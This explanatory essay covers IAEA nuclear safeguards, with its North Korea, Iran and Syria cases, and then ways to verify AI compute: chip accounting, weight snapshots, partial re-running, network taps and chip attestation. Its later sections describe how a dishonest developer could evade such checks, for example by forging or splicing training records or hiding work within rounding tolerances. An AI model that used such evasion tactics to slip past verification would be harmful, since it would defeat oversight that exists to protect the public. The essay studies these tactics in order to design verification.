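The inspectors can do all this without learning the recipe. The owner could not simply lock the building, because the inspectors then could not give any assurance about it. The state can also tell the agency in its declarations where it may want managed access. This gives both sides time to prepare and makes a request less likely to look like an attempt to hide something.

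Managed access works in this example because the inspectors have a narrow question and can answer it from physical evidence. It would be harder if the evidence were itself secret, for example if the inspectors had to read the notebooks to know what the machine did. The two sides may also disagree about how much may be covered. Article 7 provides no arbiter, so the agency would have to negotiate or take the matter to its Board.

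### What happens to the information?

Inspectors learn a lot even when the machines are covered. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and bars it from sharing what it learns with other states, companies or individuals. The agency may publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

The Protocol would give the IAEA much more information, so its negotiators wanted stricter confidentiality rules. Article 15 requires a "stringent regime" that covers how staff handle confidential information, their conditions of employment and what happens after a suspected breach. The Board must approve this regime and review it periodically. When the Secretariat presented its rules in March 1997, the Board generally endorsed them but asked for improvements, and many members wanted outside experts to help.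 The IAEA also keeps environmental samples anonymous during laboratory analysis, so analysts do not know which country's plant a sample came from.

These rules probably make states more willing to let inspectors in, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the agency's work. For example, a government that doubts the agency's favourable conclusion about a neighbour cannot ask to see the inspectors' notes.

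### Judging the state as a whole

Before 1991, the IAEA evaluated each nuclear facility separately. It now also considers a country's whole nuclear programme and checks whether all the information is consistent. Analysts compare the country's declarations with inspection results, environmental samples, satellite images, published research, trade data and information from other governments. By 1997, a committee of senior safeguards staff was reviewing these evaluations and recommending what to follow up.

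A single oddity may mean very little. A university might publish a paper on uranium chemistry for innocent reasons, and a company might buy strong metal tubes for an oil well. If the same country has also declared less uranium than its mines could produce, the analysts have reason to ask the government for clarification. They can also request complementary access and revise their evaluation.

In a country with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, the agency can eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities. Without the broader conclusion, the agency can conclude at most that declared material remained in peaceful use.

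A Protocol does not guarantee the broader conclusion. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements also had Protocols, and the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of those 137. The number was again 75 for 2025, with evaluations still under way for another 63 states, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Ukraine was one of the states that did not receive the broader conclusion. The agency found nothing there to suggest a weapons programme, but conditions beyond Ukraine's control had prevented it from verifying some previously declared material.

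States that receive the broader conclusion can also expect fewer inspections. If the agency is satisfied that a state has no secret plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, it can inspect an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times. The Board took note of this approach, called integrated safeguards, in 2002.

### Does this invite discrimination?

The IAEA next planned to tailor inspections to each state, including those without the broader conclusion, an approach it called the state-level concept. In 2012 Russia objected, and several other countries shared some of its concerns. They feared that the agency would make political and subjective judgements about states, and so might treat two countries with similar plants very differently. They asked what counted as "safeguards-relevant information", and what authority the Secretariat had to introduce the concept without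 the approval of the Board or the General Conference. Some suspected that the Secretariat was making decisions in private and would demand measures that their agreements did not cover.

Arms Control Today presents the challenge as surprising, since Russia is a nuclear-weapon state with no comprehensive agreement of its own and had supported the earlier reforms. But Rockwood, who had helped run the system, admits that the Secretariat needed to explain itself better. Russia's motives don't settle whether its objection was sound. Information from other governments is an obvious concern, because countries with large intelligence services can supply more of it and may be more eager to supply it about enemies than friends.

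The Secretariat answered in an eleven-page report in August 2013 and a longer supplement in 2014. It said it would pursue the same general objectives in every state with a comprehensive agreement and stay within each state's legal obligations. Its analysts would work out the technically plausible ways for a state to obtain material for a weapon, then choose inspections to detect the steps along each path. They would adjust the plan using a fixed list of factors, including the state's nuclear industry, the capability of its accounting system and its cooperation with the agency. The Board took note of the 2013 report but did not approve it. The General Conference later welcomed the clarifications in the supplement, according to the IAEA.

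The fixed list is a good answer to the charge that the agency can treat states however it likes, but applying it still requires judgement. Two analysts can count the same reactors and disagree about how cooperative a government has been. Inspecting every similar plant equally often, and looking no further, would also be biased. The agency would spend most of its time in countries with large declared industries and give very little attention to a country with a few declared plants and a secret programme.

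## How well have safeguards worked?

IAEA inspectors have a good record of checking declared nuclear material and a mixed record of finding hidden material. In North Korea, they caught a false declaration within months. The system is weakest once a government stops cooperating, because the agency can report it to other governments but cannot force its way in, and those governments often disagree about how to respond. In Iran, the agency has lost track of enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs.

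### North Korea's declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. In its initial report that May, it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1% of a significant quantity. It said it had separated all of this in one experiment in 1990, using damaged fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the building where the separation had taken place and sent the samples to laboratories abroad. One kind of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again, so its amount shows how long ago somebody separated the plutonium:

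americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

Here t is the number of years since separation. The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991, whereas plutonium from a single experiment would have given a single date.

The laboratories also compared the declared plutonium with the liquid waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should contain the same mixture of plutonium isotopes. The mixtures did not match, so North Korea seemed to have plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown to anyone. The agency could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

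American satellite photographs showed two places near the plant where North Korea appeared to have hidden nuclear waste, which could have helped to determine the amount. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection of both on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. On 25 February the Board gave it a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

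The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council the same day. In May the Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, the country suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. The following spring it unloaded the reactor without letting inspectors record where each fuel rod had been, which destroyed much of the remaining evidence about its past production.

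In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, but the deal allowed North Korea to put off the disputed inspection for years. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

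The detection was impressive, since inspectors disproved North Korea's declaration about 90 grams of plutonium using traces that the operators had failed to clean up. It also depended on North Korea letting them in. The response was much less successful, but the inspectors' findings did lead to the negotiations that stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years.

### Why are special inspections so rare?

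The IAEA has requested only one other special inspection to look into undeclared activities, in Romania in 1992, where the new government had invited the agency to examine its predecessor's activities. No government that opposed a special inspection of this kind has ever allowed one.

The IAEA rarely requests special inspections, partly because it has to know where to look, and it usually learns this from satellite images or another country's intelligence service. The political difficulty is greater. Because requests are so rare, each one amounts to a public accusation, and the Director General needs to be confident that the Board will support it. If the state still refuses, the Board has to either escalate the dispute or let everyone see that a refusal has no consequences. North Korea's response in 1993 gave later directors a strong reason to try something milder first.

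In 2007, Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria allowed one visit to the ruins in 2008, then refused further access. The agency never requested a special inspection. In 2011, its Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. Syria cooperated enough to settle the matter only after the Assad government fell, as Grossi told the agency's General Conference in September 2026, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026).

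Complementary access under the Additional Protocol has also made special inspections less necessary, because it is routine and less accusatory. But a state can avoid it by declining to bring a Protocol into force, which leaves special inspections as the agency's only formal means of reaching an undeclared site. The agency probably should have used special inspections often for minor questions from the beginning, so that a request on a serious matter would be less of a shock.

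### Iran from 2002 to the strikes of 2025

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed two secret sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran had been under comprehensive safeguards since 1974, but inspectors had not discovered either site. At the time, Iran had to send the agency a new plant's design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not clearly a breach in itself. But when inspectors followed up, they found that Iran had imported uranium and separated small amounts of plutonium without reporting either.

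Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 until February 2006, when the Board reported it to the Security Council. Over the next four years, the Council passed six resolutions, four of which imposed sanctions. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed another enrichment plant, built into a mountain at Fordow, which Iran had disclosed to the agency only days earlier.

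Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% in return for sanctions relief. It applied the Protocol again from January 2016, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), and let the agency monitor the workshops where it made centrifuges. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

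Complementary access still worked in 2020, though slowly. Iran refused for months to let inspectors into two suspect sites. It agreed to admit them on 26 August, and they had taken samples at one site by mid-September, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. Iran had plenty of time to clean up, but traces of man-made uranium remained.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Protocol, so inspectors lost this kind of access altogether, though they could still visit declared plants. According to Crisis Group, Grossi warned the Board later that year that Iran was also keeping inspectors from their own monitoring equipment, and that he was losing confidence in the agency's continuity of knowledge.

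On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant for failing to explain undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Before the war, the agency had said it had "no indication" of a systematic Iranian weapons programme, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

### What inspectors can no longer check

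Inspectors returned to some sites that autumn. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September. By November, Iran had admitted inspectors to almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran but none of the bombed ones, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding more information, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped all its work in Iran.

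The IAEA has since been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June, September and October. The October visit is reported in a Persian text that the Iranian news site Tabnak published as Grossi's report of 13 November 2026. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said in that report that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material.

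The most urgent gap in safeguards concerns Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of it on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

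The agency aims to check such material every month. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by mid-November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months, though it had inspected Iranian sites almost daily before the strikes. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg is still at one site. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran kept some of the 60% uranium, but they do not show what the vehicles were carrying.

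Inspectors have not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they don't know how many centrifuges Iran has or whether it has set some aside for a hidden plant. That month Iran also ended its practice of sending the IAEA the design of a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but the agency had to cancel its first inspection in June 2025 and does not know exactly where the plant is. Even if Iran reopened every bombed site, inspectors would need old production records to work out how many centrifuges it has, and Iran controls those records.

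None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything. Iran's ambassador to the agency said that the strikes had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). That is a reasonable explanation for keeping inspectors out of a collapsed tunnel, but a poor one for failing to send a written account of the uranium or for closing undamaged laboratories that inspectors had visited the previous autumn. Iran also argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks.

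### The yearly conclusions

Most countries cause the agency far less trouble. Each year it reports what it could conclude about every state where it applied safeguards. It drew conclusions for 175 of 190 states in 2024 and 179 of 190 in 2025, according to the IAEA and Sada El-Balad. For the 182 with comprehensive agreements, the results were:

| Conclusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the broader conclusion) | 75 | 75 |
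| Declared material remained in peaceful activities; Additional Protocol in force | 61 | 63 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities; no Protocol in force | 31 | 32 |
| No conclusion, because of an old small quantities protocol | 15 | 11 |
| Separate finding | – | 1 |

The separate finding for 2025 concerns Iran. The IAEA found no sign of diversion there, but a June 2026 Board resolution notes that the agency could not draw a conclusion about previously declared material (IAEA, 2026).

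Small quantities protocols, introduced in 1974, suspend most of the safeguards agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material. Under the original text, such a country did not have to send the IAEA an initial report or admit inspectors, so nobody could check that it had so little. In 2005 the Board called this a weakness and approved a revised text that restored both duties. Each country has to accept the revision, and fifteen had not done so by the end of 2024. The IAEA (2025) explains that it no longer draws conclusions for these countries because of the limits on its inspectors and the time that has passed since 2005.

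Most of these countries probably have nothing to hide and few officials to deal with the paperwork. But Saudi Arabia, which wants to build nuclear power stations, didn't rescind its old protocol until 2024. Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia changed theirs in 2025.

The total of 179 out of 190, or 94%, is a weak measure of success because it gives Iran the same weight as a country with one hospital laboratory and combines conclusions of very different strength. For 95 states in 2025, the agency vouched only for material that the state had declared, a check that would not have exposed Iraq before 1991.

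### Members that pay late

The agency also does this work while some members are behind on their contributions. According to a computer-generated news summary by AllMind, overdue contributions totaled roughly €135 million in late 2025, and the shortage could affect operations and salaries. If that figure is right, the arrears equaled nearly a third of the agency's operational regular budget for 2026.

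Under the IAEA Statute, a member loses its vote only when it owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two years, so a government can pay very late without penalty. Some donors cover part of the shortfall with voluntary payments, but they can choose what to support. An inspectorate that depends on these payments has less control over its priorities.

### Has the system deterred anyone?

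Safeguards are supposed to deter governments from cheating, but successful deterrence would leave almost no evidence. If inspectors have found no secret programme in a country, its government may have feared detection, may never have wanted a bomb, or may have a programme that nobody has found.

Five states with comprehensive safeguards agreements are known to have run substantial secret nuclear programmes: Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. If each programme had a 50% chance of exposure, we would expect about five more to have stayed secret. If the chance was 90%, the expected number of undiscovered programmes is about 0.5. Nobody knows the true chance, so the five known cases can't show whether the system is very good or rather bad.

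Discouragingly, the IAEA's own measurements first exposed only one of the five countries, North Korea. Iraq's programme came to light after its defeat in war, and exiles or foreign intelligence services exposed the others. However, none of the five had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. This could mean that the Protocol deters cheating, or that governments planning to cheat don't ratify it. South Korea's case offers some support for the first explanation. Its Protocol came into force in February 2004, and that August it told the agency that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. It might have kept quiet if it had not been preparing wider declarations that inspectors could check.

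Deterrence also depends on what happens to a government after it is caught. If p is the chance of detection, cheating pays when

(1 − p) × gain from success > p × penalty if caught

Suppose a government would gain 10 units from building a bomb undetected and lose 40 if caught. Any chance of detection above 20% would deter it. If it expected an ally's veto to reduce the penalty to 2, the chance of detection would have to exceed 83%. Better cameras cannot easily make up for such a large drop in the penalty.

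### What is an alarm worth?

The record of enforcement is uneven, and it depends heavily on which permanent members of the Security Council are friends of the accused.

| Case | Who first exposed it | Access afterwards | Response of the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992 | IAEA, through samples | Refused at two suspected waste sites | Call to cooperate; sanctions only from 2006 |
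| Iran, 2002 | Exiled opposition group | Wide until February 2006 | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Libya, 2003 | American and British intelligence | Full, after Libya gave up its programme | None needed |
| Syria, 2007 | Israeli and American intelligence | One visit to the bombed site | None |
| Iran, from 2019 | IAEA, through samples, partly following Israeli information | Partial, then almost none | Old sanctions back in force from 2025 |

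Defenders of safeguards can reasonably say that an inspectorate has done its job once it has warned governments in time for them to act. North Korea tested its first bomb more than thirteen years after Blix requested the special inspection, so governments had plenty of time. In Iran's case, the Board's 2006 report led to sanctions, which helped produce the 2015 agreement, and for several years Iran enriched less uranium and was inspected more closely than before.

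The Board reported Iran to the Security Council again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the resolution's sponsors presented the referral as an obligation under the IAEA's Statute and a way to uphold the integrity of safeguards. Ali Vaez of Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China, which had both voted against it, could block any action, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Vaez is probably right that the referral won't lead to new sanctions, but the vote puts on record that most of the Board rejects Iran's position.

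An alarm can also lead to a response that makes inspection harder. Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's June 2025 finding. It had other motives and had already been preparing, so the finding may not have affected its decision. But Iran now accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as legal cover for their strikes, and other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors helps an enemy choose targets. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants and ended almost all of the monitoring that would have shown where the uranium went.

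Long delays in reporting non-compliance to the UN Security Council further weaken safeguards. The Board took fifteen months to report its 2025 finding on Iran, and postponed the report three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It had reported North Korea on the same day it found non-compliance. The Board could adopt a fixed deadline for reporting, which would address the delay but not the Security Council veto. A deadline might also make some members more reluctant to find a state in non-compliance, since they could no longer negotiate between the finding and the report.

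## What would be counted and checked for AI compute?

Inspectors would need to account for the AI chips a developer has and the work those chips did. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so inspectors could count them much as the IAEA counts fuel assemblies. The work leaves no physical residue, so inspectors would have to infer it from logs, electricity meters or network traffic, or by rerunning calculations. Researchers have designed several ways to do this but have tested only parts of them, mostly on small models.

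### Chips and chip-hours

The account of chips would look like a nuclear material balance:

missing chips = opening stock + deliveries − chips sold, moved or scrapped − closing stock

As with sealed fuel assemblies, the difference between the number of chips listed and the number counted should be exactly zero. Shavit points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that manufacturers often burn a serial number into each chip, so an inspector can check it against the list. Scher and Thiergart think in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than buildings, because few companies make the chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several data centres. The count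 would still miss any chips in hidden data centres, and inspectors would need other kinds of access to find them.

The account of work would be in chip-hours:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours in the period − declared work − idle and repair time

This balance is much harder to check because inspectors can't go back and measure computation that nobody recorded at the time. Plutonium that leaves a plant still exists somewhere, and inspectors who doubt a figure can measure the remaining stock again. But a chip that has spent three months on a secret training run looks the same afterwards as one that was switched off. The trained model may survive, but it is a file that someone can copy and take away without changing anything at the site.

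### A balance for 100,000 chips

A data centre with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time.

The developer's records account for 205.2 million chip-hours as declared work, idle time and repairs. The other 10.8 million, or 5%, are unexplained. At the same utilisation, those hours are enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The developer could therefore account for 95% of its chips' time and still have secretly trained a model large enough to come under the Act's strictest rules.

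Only 3.2% of the time would be enough for 10²⁵ operations. By the IAEA's usual statistics, inspectors can reliably detect a loss only if it is at least 3.29 standard errors, so the standard error of this balance would have to be about 1% or less. The IAEA expects the same precision of plants that reprocess plutonium, which suggests it would be hard to achieve. A larger site would be even harder to check, because with a million chips, 10²⁵ operations would be only 0.3% of 90 days' work, and the standard error would have to be about 0.1%.

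### How much does utilisation matter?

Inspectors could probably measure chip-hours well, because electricity meters show when a server is working and cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. They would find it much harder to determine how many operations the chips performed in each hour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), reports that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware, the type of work and the skill of the engineers. For training, developers commonly reach about 50%.

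Suppose the developer in the example truthfully declares jobs that required 2.95 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% utilisation, these jobs would fill 95% of the site's time. If the engineers had really achieved a higher figure, the same jobs would have finished sooner and left the chips free for something else. Leaving idle time aside, the gap grows quickly:

| Utilisation actually achieved | Time taken by declared jobs | Time left over | Operations possible in that time |
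|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 5% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% | 84% | 16% | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 76% | 24% | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 60% | 63% | 37% | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

A developer that accounted for every chip-hour at 40% utilization could still hide 10²⁵ operations by achieving 41.3%. Ordinary variation could account for a good part of that difference. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

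Baker and colleagues describe three ways to balance the books in spite of this:

1. Inspectors count chip-hours and assume that the developer worked as efficiently as anyone plausibly could. A developer then gains nothing by understating its utilisation.
2. They estimate the operations from the electricity that the chips used, and limit how far this estimate may exceed the operations that the declared jobs required. The two figures differ because chips often repeat a calculation instead of storing its result.
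3. They compare the pattern of power use or network traffic over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce.

The first method would cast suspicion on an honest but inefficient developer. If inspectors assumed 50% utilisation and the engineers had achieved 40%, a fifth of the site's time would seem unaccounted for even if the developer had declared everything. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers become more efficient, but this might give a rival valuable engineering knowledge. The second method depends on how much energy each operation takes, which varies with number format, memory traffic, temperature and chip age. With the third, a cheat might be able to run the declared job in fewer hours while preserving its pattern.

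Using the first and third methods together seems most promising, because an engineering trick that raised utilisation above the assumed level might also change the pattern. But nobody yet knows how small the remaining error would be, and the example allows an error of only about 1%.

A dishonest developer could also inflate the declared work by declaring one job twice, or by submitting code full of pointless calculations that the chips never performed. The total would then balance, so inspectors also need to check whether the declared jobs took place.

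### Choosing which chips to inspect

A large secret training run needs many chips, so even a small random sample is likely to include one of them. Suppose the developer misused 5,000 of its 100,000 chips. Inspectors who chose about 60 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 5,000, according to the formula the IAEA uses for containers.

This result requires a complete list of chips and a check that always reveals misuse. If the check revealed misuse only half the time, inspectors would need to examine about 118 chips. If it never did, they would not find any misuse even by examining all 100,000. Reading a serial number shows only that a chip is present, so most of the technical research is about finding a check that shows what the chip has been doing.

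### Shavit's logged snapshots

Shavit's 2023 scheme relies on snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each chip holds part of them during training, so a snapshot is evidence of the chip's work:

1. At random moments, built-in software briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage.
2. The software computes a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce, and stores it where the developer can't alter it.
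3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. An inspector selects chips at random, checks their serial numbers, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
5. The developer shows which training run produced each hash, and both sides test whether the transcript is genuine.
6. The inspector uses the transcript to work out the total training compute, or to check any other rule.

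Snapshots have to happen at random times because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one. Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot every ten days on average. A chip that worked on a secret run for a full month would then have about a 95% chance of holding at least one incriminating hash.

A snapshot taken early in a secret run would show only a model that was still under the threshold. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs that use at least twice the threshold, so inspectors would have to set it at half the amount of compute they want to detect. Training more slowly on fewer chips helps a cheater very little, because the longer run gives inspectors more chances to examine each chip.

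Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to make 771 chip inspections a year at a developer with 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. They would need only 60 for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but 24,300 for a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Several developers might also each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so an international inspectorate might have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. If that stock were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

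That estimate is useful as an order of magnitude but is probably too low now. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, so ten million may no longer cover the world's stock. Shavit also offered only a design. Many existing chips lack the security features it needs, and owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, which the logging software can't reliably tell apart from training. Until somebody solves that problem, some chips would have to be exempt, and anyone trying to cheat would want to use those.

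### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues start from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. For AI, inspectors would need to know that the declared work took place as described and complied with the rules, that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that there were no large hidden stocks of chips. The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all of this:

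| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of what the chip ran | A well-funded attacker could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Nobody can yet prove from the samples that only the declared job ran |
| Sensors | Power use and other physical measurements, together with partial re-running | Uncertain utilisation and forged records |
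| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A few loyal employees may be able to keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's answers | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three checks could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified with the first three, but they expect a determined state to evade these checks until substantial further research is done.

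The paper calls the layers "largely independent", which seems overstated for the technical ones. Network taps and sensors both rely on re-running some of the declared work and on computers that the two sides trust. A developer who could forge a record that passed the re-run would weaken both layers.

### Re-running part of the work

Inspectors could repeat the whole of a declared training run to check it, but this would cost as much as the original. Partial re-running is cheaper:

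1. During training, the developer regularly saves the state of the model.
2. Inspectors choose some pairs of consecutive saved states at random.
3. On a secure computer, they repeat the training between the two states in each pair, with the declared code and data.
4. They check whether the result is close enough to the second state.
5. They run further tests for forgeries.

How much computation inspectors must repeat depends on how often the developer saves the model. Suppose a declared run used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and 5% of its record is false. With 1,000 stretches between saved states, inspectors would have to repeat about 59 for a 95% chance of including a false one. That would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is itself above the EU's threshold. With 100,000 stretches, they would repeat about the same number using a hundredth of the computation, but the developer would have to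 store a hundred times as many copies of the model.

Forgeries are the main difficulty. A developer could join the records of two different runs. Only the stretch containing the join would be false, and a random sample would almost certainly miss it. The developer could also write "training" code that loads weights prepared in advance. Inspectors can require a random starting point and a random order for the data, which makes a false run hard to plan. They can also test whether each saved model remembers the data it has just seen. These defences have passed only a few experiments, and random ordering doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which a model generates much of its own training data.

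A re-run may not match the original exactly, even if no one has cheated. AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Inspectors must either reproduce the order or decide how much difference to tolerate, and a cheat could hide something within that tolerance.

### Monitoring the network

Chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, so a device on the cables between them can collect evidence without anyone having to open a chip. Baker and colleagues note that a connection between servers may carry about 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The device can therefore keep only a sample or summary of the data.

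*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a way to do this without giving inspectors the developer's secrets:

1. Network taps compute hashes of the passing traffic and send only the signed hashes to the inspectors.
2. The developer stores the traffic itself, or enough information to reproduce it.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
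4. The developer loads the matching data into an isolated room at its own site. It can't substitute other data, because the hashes would not match.
5. Three small computer clusters repeat the work separately. The developer trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party supplies the last.
6. If all three agree, an answer in a format fixed in advance leaves the room.

This scheme doesn't require either side to trust the other's computers, and it can be used in existing data centres. But the taps are useful only if they capture all the traffic, so inspectors would have to check the cabling and watch for hidden radio or acoustic links.

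Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler use of the network. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still run models for users, which takes little outside traffic, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would mostly check cables and switches, which they can count, instead of reconstructing past work. This limit would not be workable at training sites, so it would mainly reduce the number of chips that need closer checks.

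### Evidence from the chip itself

A chip can also produce a signed statement of what it ran, called an attestation. When the chip starts up, it checks that its basic software is an approved version. That software then records the code, model and data in each job and signs the record with a secret key inside the chip. The chip keeps a count of the records so the developer can't delete one unnoticed. Inspectors could compare the chip-hours in the records with the chip-hours the site had available.

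Attestation gives the most direct view of a chip's work, but it relies on hardware in the developer's possession. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that whoever controls the server can reset or forge its counters. The H100 offers confidential computing, which hides data from the server's owner while the chip processes it. But researchers have broken this protection cheaply, and Nvidia says the feature does not cover advanced physical attacks.

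Better chips would take years to spread. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Tamper-evident packaging and random inspections might make existing chips secure enough against a company that fears a fine, but a government with its own chip engineers would be much harder to guard against.

### What has been tested so far?

The tests so far show that several pieces can work, usually on a small scale and without a determined cheat:

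- **Exact replay.** The working draft reports a bit-for-bit replay of the output of Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion weights. This answers the problem of rounding, at least for running a small finished model. The software was not built for speed, and replaying a large training run would be a much bigger task.
- **Automated inspectors.** According to the draft, Hausenloy and Li used Anthropic's Claude model to read measurements such as power use and temperature. It judged whether chips were training a model or running one, and how large the model was. A developer trying to disguise its work would make this harder.
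- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** These let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the model. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text. The chip could do the calculation itself in under a second, so such proofs are practical only for small samples.
- **Confidential tests.** Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety tests using confidential computing. It showed that a public body and a developer can share sensitive material in this way, but not that the hardware would withstand an attack by a state.

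Monfared and colleagues tested a method that doesn't require trusted hardware. A computer sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. Some puzzles occupy the chip's calculating units and others its memory, so a chip secretly doing other work should answer late. This could help inspectors check a claim that chips were idle. But the puzzles use power and compete with legitimate work, and inspectors can't tell from a late answer what else the chip was doing. Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators rather than proofs.

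Other parts of the network scheme remain undemonstrated. The draft lists splitting optical signals at the speeds modern data centres use, which engineers are now testing, and timing tests that could distinguish one server's memory from another's. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research and development, and tests since then have done little to change that.

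### Krawec's ratings

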